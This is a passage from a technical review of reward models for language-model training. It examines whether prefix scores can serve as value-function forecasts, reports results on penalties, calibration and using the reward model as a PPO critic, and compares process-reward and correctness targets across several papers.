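| Qwen3 32B | 88.9% | 93.6% (+0.1) | 0.01 | 0.34 |

The two smallest models improved least, although log-ratio models built on the same language models reached 74% and 75%. Networks of that size can evidently use the information in the first half, but this training did not teach them to. As with the ordinary models, the two largest received more updates, so size alone may not explain their lead.

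The last two columns allow a rough check. If a forecast's changes are spread evenly over a response, its mean squared distance from the final score is about half the response's length in tokens times the mean squared jump. The 32B model's figures fit responses of about 70 tokens, though rounding makes this imprecise. The 0.6B model's figures fit only responses of about seven tokens, so most of its jumps must still be noise.

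Nikulkov also tried each penalty alone on the Llama model. A smoothness weight of 0.03 reduced the mean squared jump from 7.98 to 0.15, but middle-token accuracy rose only from 53.4% to 56.1%, so removing nearly all the noise improved the forecast only slightly. A smoothness weight of 3 raised middle-token accuracy to 82.1% and lowered accuracy at the end by about a point. The lookahead penalty with a weight of 0.01 raised middle-token accuracy to 77.9% without lowering accuracy at the end. With a weight of 1, it lowered accuracy at the end to 72.8%.

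The printed results at high weights contradict Nikulkov's statement that accuracy at the end falls faster when training doesn't fix the final score as a target. With a weight of 1, accuracy at the end is 83.8% without the fixed target and 72.8% with it.

What the models learned depended strongly on their training data. A model trained on the Skywork comparisons correctly ranked 84.6% of pairs of half-finished Skywork responses, but only 58.0% of those from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. Its accuracy on finished responses also fell, from 92.1% to 62.6%.

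The same dependence appears on ProcessBench, the test of finding errors in math solutions. A Llama model trained with the two penalties on math solutions labeled only by their final answers had an average F1 score of 44.9, slightly above the best log-ratio model's 43.2. The version trained on general preferences scored 23.7. If the penalties mainly revealed a general ability to predict how a text will end, that version should have scored higher, though it may be poor at judging math.

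### Are the new scores true forecasts?

Nikulkov applied the three forecast tests to models trained this way, separately for chosen and rejected responses. Early scores are too low on average for chosen responses and too high for rejected ones, and both biases shrink as the text continues. Separating the responses by outcome would produce this pattern even if the forecasts were perfect.

The squared error also falls over the course of a response, as it should. For rejected responses it falls quickly at first and then slowly. Nikulkov suggests that the model detects wrong information early but can't rule out a later right answer until it has processed more of the text. Some error remains until the end-of-text token, where the score often jumps.

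The scores fail the remaining test because the error is positively correlated with the prefix score. Responses with high prefix scores tend to end even higher, and those with low ones even lower, so the forecasts are too close to the average. Confident wording could cause the opposite problem, overconfident forecasts that are too far from the average.

Sorting the responses by outcome pushes the correlation down, so it can't explain the positive sign. A chosen response with a low prefix score probably improved a lot to win, while one with a high prefix score could win without improving much. The true tendency toward the average may therefore be stronger than the plots show.

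Nikulkov concludes that the model doesn't fully use the information in the text. Another possible explanation is that the prefix scores are too close to the average. If prefixes that score 2 points above average end up 3 points above it, and the same ratio holds for other scores, multiplying every prefix score's deviation from the average by 1.5 would remove the correlation without any new information. This may happen because the Bradley-Terry loss keeps widening the gaps between final scores during training, and the prefix scores lag behind.

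One example suggests that the 32B model's score differs from V in another way. When the prompt asks for the capital of Italy, the score falls at the beginning of "It is Rome" and rises sharply at "Rome". With a competent policy, V would hardly change at either point, because "Rome" is almost certain to follow "It is". The score may be a forecast for a mixture of writers who often get the answer wrong, or it may still partly reflect the quality of the text so far.

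### Using the reward model as its own critic

If a reward model's prefix scores approximate V, PPO doesn't need a separate critic. Nikulkov trained a Llama 3.1 8B policy using a frozen reward model of the new kind as both the reward model and the critic. Peak memory fell by 27%, from 75.1 to 54.8 gigabytes, and each training step took 19% less time. A different reward model scored the resulting responses about as highly as those from ordinary PPO.

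Another version kept the critic up to date by training a small set of added weights. This saved the same amount of memory but no time. A language model acting as judge preferred the resulting policy's responses in 33.7% of comparisons and those from ordinary PPO in 34.3%. In the rest, the result was a tie or depended on the order of the responses.

These results are useful for saving resources, but they test the forecasts only weakly. Nikulkov set λ to 1 in the advantage formula, so each advantage is the final reward minus the critic's output before that token. An error in that output shifts the advantages of all possible next tokens equally, so it adds noise but doesn't favor any token on average. A bad critic can therefore do much less damage here than in the math training that collapsed, where λ was 0.95. A run with a frozen ordinary reward model as the critic would show how much the forecasts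 contribute, but Nikulkov reports none.

### Other targets for an unfinished response

Developers can also train a reward model to predict something other than the average final score, and this can reverse how it ranks two openings. In an example from *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, opening A leads to an ending worth 6 or −6 with equal probability, and opening B always leads to an ending worth 4.

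| Target | Opening A | Opening B |
|---|---|---|
| Average final score (V) | 0 | 4 |
| Chance of beating the other response | 44% | 56% |
| Best possible ending | 6 | 4 |
| Chance of a positive final score | 50% | 100% |

Rashid and colleagues use the chance of winning. They give each prefix the label of its full response, so the first ten tokens of a chosen response count as preferred to the first ten of the rejected one. Their Lemma 2 states that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model,

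σ(r(prefix 1) − r(prefix 2)) = P(response 1 is preferred | both prefixes)

This is a forecast, but of a contest. In the example, B's score would be only 0.24 above A's, although V differs by 4.

But the equation can't hold for all prefixes at once. Suppose an opening C always leads to an ending worth 0. A beats C half the time, so A and C need equal scores, while B needs to score 4 points above C. B would then score 4 points above A instead of 0.24. The trained scores must therefore be a compromise that depends on which prefixes are compared most often in the data.

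*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* argues that inherited labels can also undervalue the opening of the best response. Suppose the best response beats a second response, which beats two poor responses that share the best one's opening. That opening has lost two of its three comparisons, so it gets a lower score than the second response's opening. The paper instead trains each prefix score to equal the highest score available after one more token. Repeating this step to the end of the response gives the score of the best possible ending.

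On summaries of Reddit posts, guidance from this model gave an average reward of 2.05, versus 1.56 for inherited labels and 1.15 for a model trained on the plain average (standard errors were 0.15 to 0.19). Generation took 5 minutes instead of about 30, mainly because the model scores every possible next token in one pass. But the best ending is far too optimistic as a forecast. A policy could correct almost any early mistake in its next sentence, so the target hardly falls after a mistake, even if the policy almost never makes the correction.

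Reward models can also be trained to measure progress, which differs from V. If an agent always succeeds, V stays constant from the start, while progress rises with every completed step. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2022) found that whole interactions in a simulated 3D house were too different to compare. The team instead asked people to mark moments when an agent made progress or a mistake, and collected about 5.1 million marks. They used the Bradley-Terry loss to train a model on pairs of moments from the same episode, so that the later moment scores higher if the mark between them is positive. The agent's reward is the change in score, so the agent gains nothing by waiting at a promising point. The resulting agents succeeded more than 90% as often as people did.

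### Training on whether the answer will be right

For questions with a right answer, V is the probability that the policy will reach it. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained models to predict this in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They sampled 100 solutions to each grade-school problem and labeled each one by whether its final answer was correct. One verifier learned to predict the label after every token, and another only after the last one. The first learned more slowly but became better at choosing finished solutions, while the second soon overfitted. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that predicting after every token encourages the verifier to judge the reasoning instead of memorizing answers.

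A model trained on this target can still learn something closer to a grade for the work so far. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict after each step whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions agreed more closely with people's judgments of whether the steps so far were correct than with the outcomes it had trained on. They caution that this may be specific to their dataset. It could happen if mistakes are the main clue to a wrong answer and correct steps reveal little about mistakes still to come.

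The two targets are easy to confuse because researchers call models trained on either one "process reward models," as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels a prefix as wrong once it contains an error, so every later prefix is also labeled wrong. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) instead defines a prefix's quality as the probability of a correct final answer, which can rise again if the policy fixes its mistake.

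Gao and colleagues apply the correctness target to log-ratio rewards. They train the average per-token log-ratio up to each point to be high throughout correct solutions and low throughout wrong ones. With Qwen3 0.6B, this gave an average ProcessBench score of 39.1, compared with 27.8 for DPO. With Qwen3 8B, the scores were 45.6 and 42.4. Giving early prefixes more weight helped the smaller model find errors (40.1) but made it worse at choosing finished solutions. Giving late prefixes more weight had the opposite effects.

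Gao and colleagues don't treat these scores as calibrated probabilities. Their initial training data contain one correct and one wrong solution to each problem, so the labels imply a 50% chance of success before the first token, however hard the problem is. The scores can rank prefixes of solutions to the same problem without measuring how often the policy will solve it.

A ranking is enough for some uses. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), which scores unfinished runs of coding agents, points out that choosing among runs on the same task requires knowing V only up to a constant shared by all the runs.

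The same reasoning complicates a result from Zhou, Cao and Ye's *From Correctness to Utility* (2026). They defined the gain of a prefix as the success rate of small language models that continue from it, minus their success rate without it. They trained a reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss on 280,000 pairs of prefixes, labeled by which prefix had the larger gain. In a search on MATH500 with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy and 100 candidates, the reward model reached 78.0%, compared with 66.0% for a model trained to estimate values on the same pool of prefixes.

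Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to the difference between gain and value. But for any one small model, gain and value rank a pair of prefixes the same way, because both prefixes belong to the same problem and the success rate without a prefix cancels. Averaging over several small models or training on pairs may explain more of the improvement. The experiment still shows that the Bradley-Terry loss can teach forecasting when developers apply it to prefixes with suitable labels.

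### How much of the label is in the first half?

Accurate rankings halfway through a response are less impressive if the first half already contains most of what people care about. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, trained reward models on only the first part of each response and tested them on RewardBench:

| Training data | Whole responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 25% |
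|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 55.6% |
| SHP (written by people) | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 67.1% |

Training on first halves worked about as well as training on whole responses, or better. This also held for human-written data, so it isn't only a product of how language models write. On held-out UltraFeedback comparisons, accuracy averaged 88% with either whole responses or first halves, 80% with the first fifth, and 71% with the first tenth.

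A reward model can produce these results without foresight. If the first sentence of one response shows a misunderstanding of the question, the model can prefer the other response by grading only the text it has seen. Cutting both responses at the same percentage of their length also leaves the longer one longer, so a preference for length can contribute.

Nikulkov's best results are close to what good grading alone would produce. The calculation used above for the log-ratio models assumes that the two halves matter equally and vary independently. By that calculation, a grader that is 93.6% accurate at the end would be about 86% accurate halfway through. The 32B model reached 88.9%. The Llama model reached 84.7%, compared with an expected 85%. A test on matched prefixes could distinguish forecasting from grading, but Nikulkov's accuracy figures don't come from such a test.

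### Did the training reveal a forecast or create one?

The baseline rankings in Nikulkov's paper are mostly at chance level. This contradicts the paper's title, *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, if the title means that the score was already a forecast before the model was trained to make one. The title could still be right if there is a forecast elsewhere in the network.

The experiment can't test that possibility, because Nikulkov trained the models with the new penalties separately from the ordinary reward models, starting both from the same language models. The penalties also changed the whole network, not only the output layer. The forecast could have come from the language model, or training could have built it from more general features, such as the ability to recognize errors.

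The small weights may also make the penalties look weaker than they were, because the formulas add up errors over every prefix. For a 200-token response and an ordinary Llama model, whose mean squared distance from the final score is 13.62, the lookahead penalty would add 0.01 × 200 × 13.62 ≈ 27 to the loss, compared with a Bradley-Terry loss of 0.69 for a pure guess. Training also used about 72,000 pairs of responses, which at 200 tokens per response supplied nearly 29 million prefixes with targets, ample data for learning a new skill.

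Learning speed would be more informative than final accuracy. Researchers could take an ordinary reward model and the language model it came from, give both the same new output layer, and train them on prefixes with the same targets. If the reward model reached a given accuracy after 1,000 responses and the language model needed 10,000, preference training would have supplied something useful for forecasting. If both needed 1,000, the useful part probably came from pretraining. Nikulkov observed how slowly a copied critic becomes accurate, but this is only half of the comparison because there is no matching critic that started from the language model.
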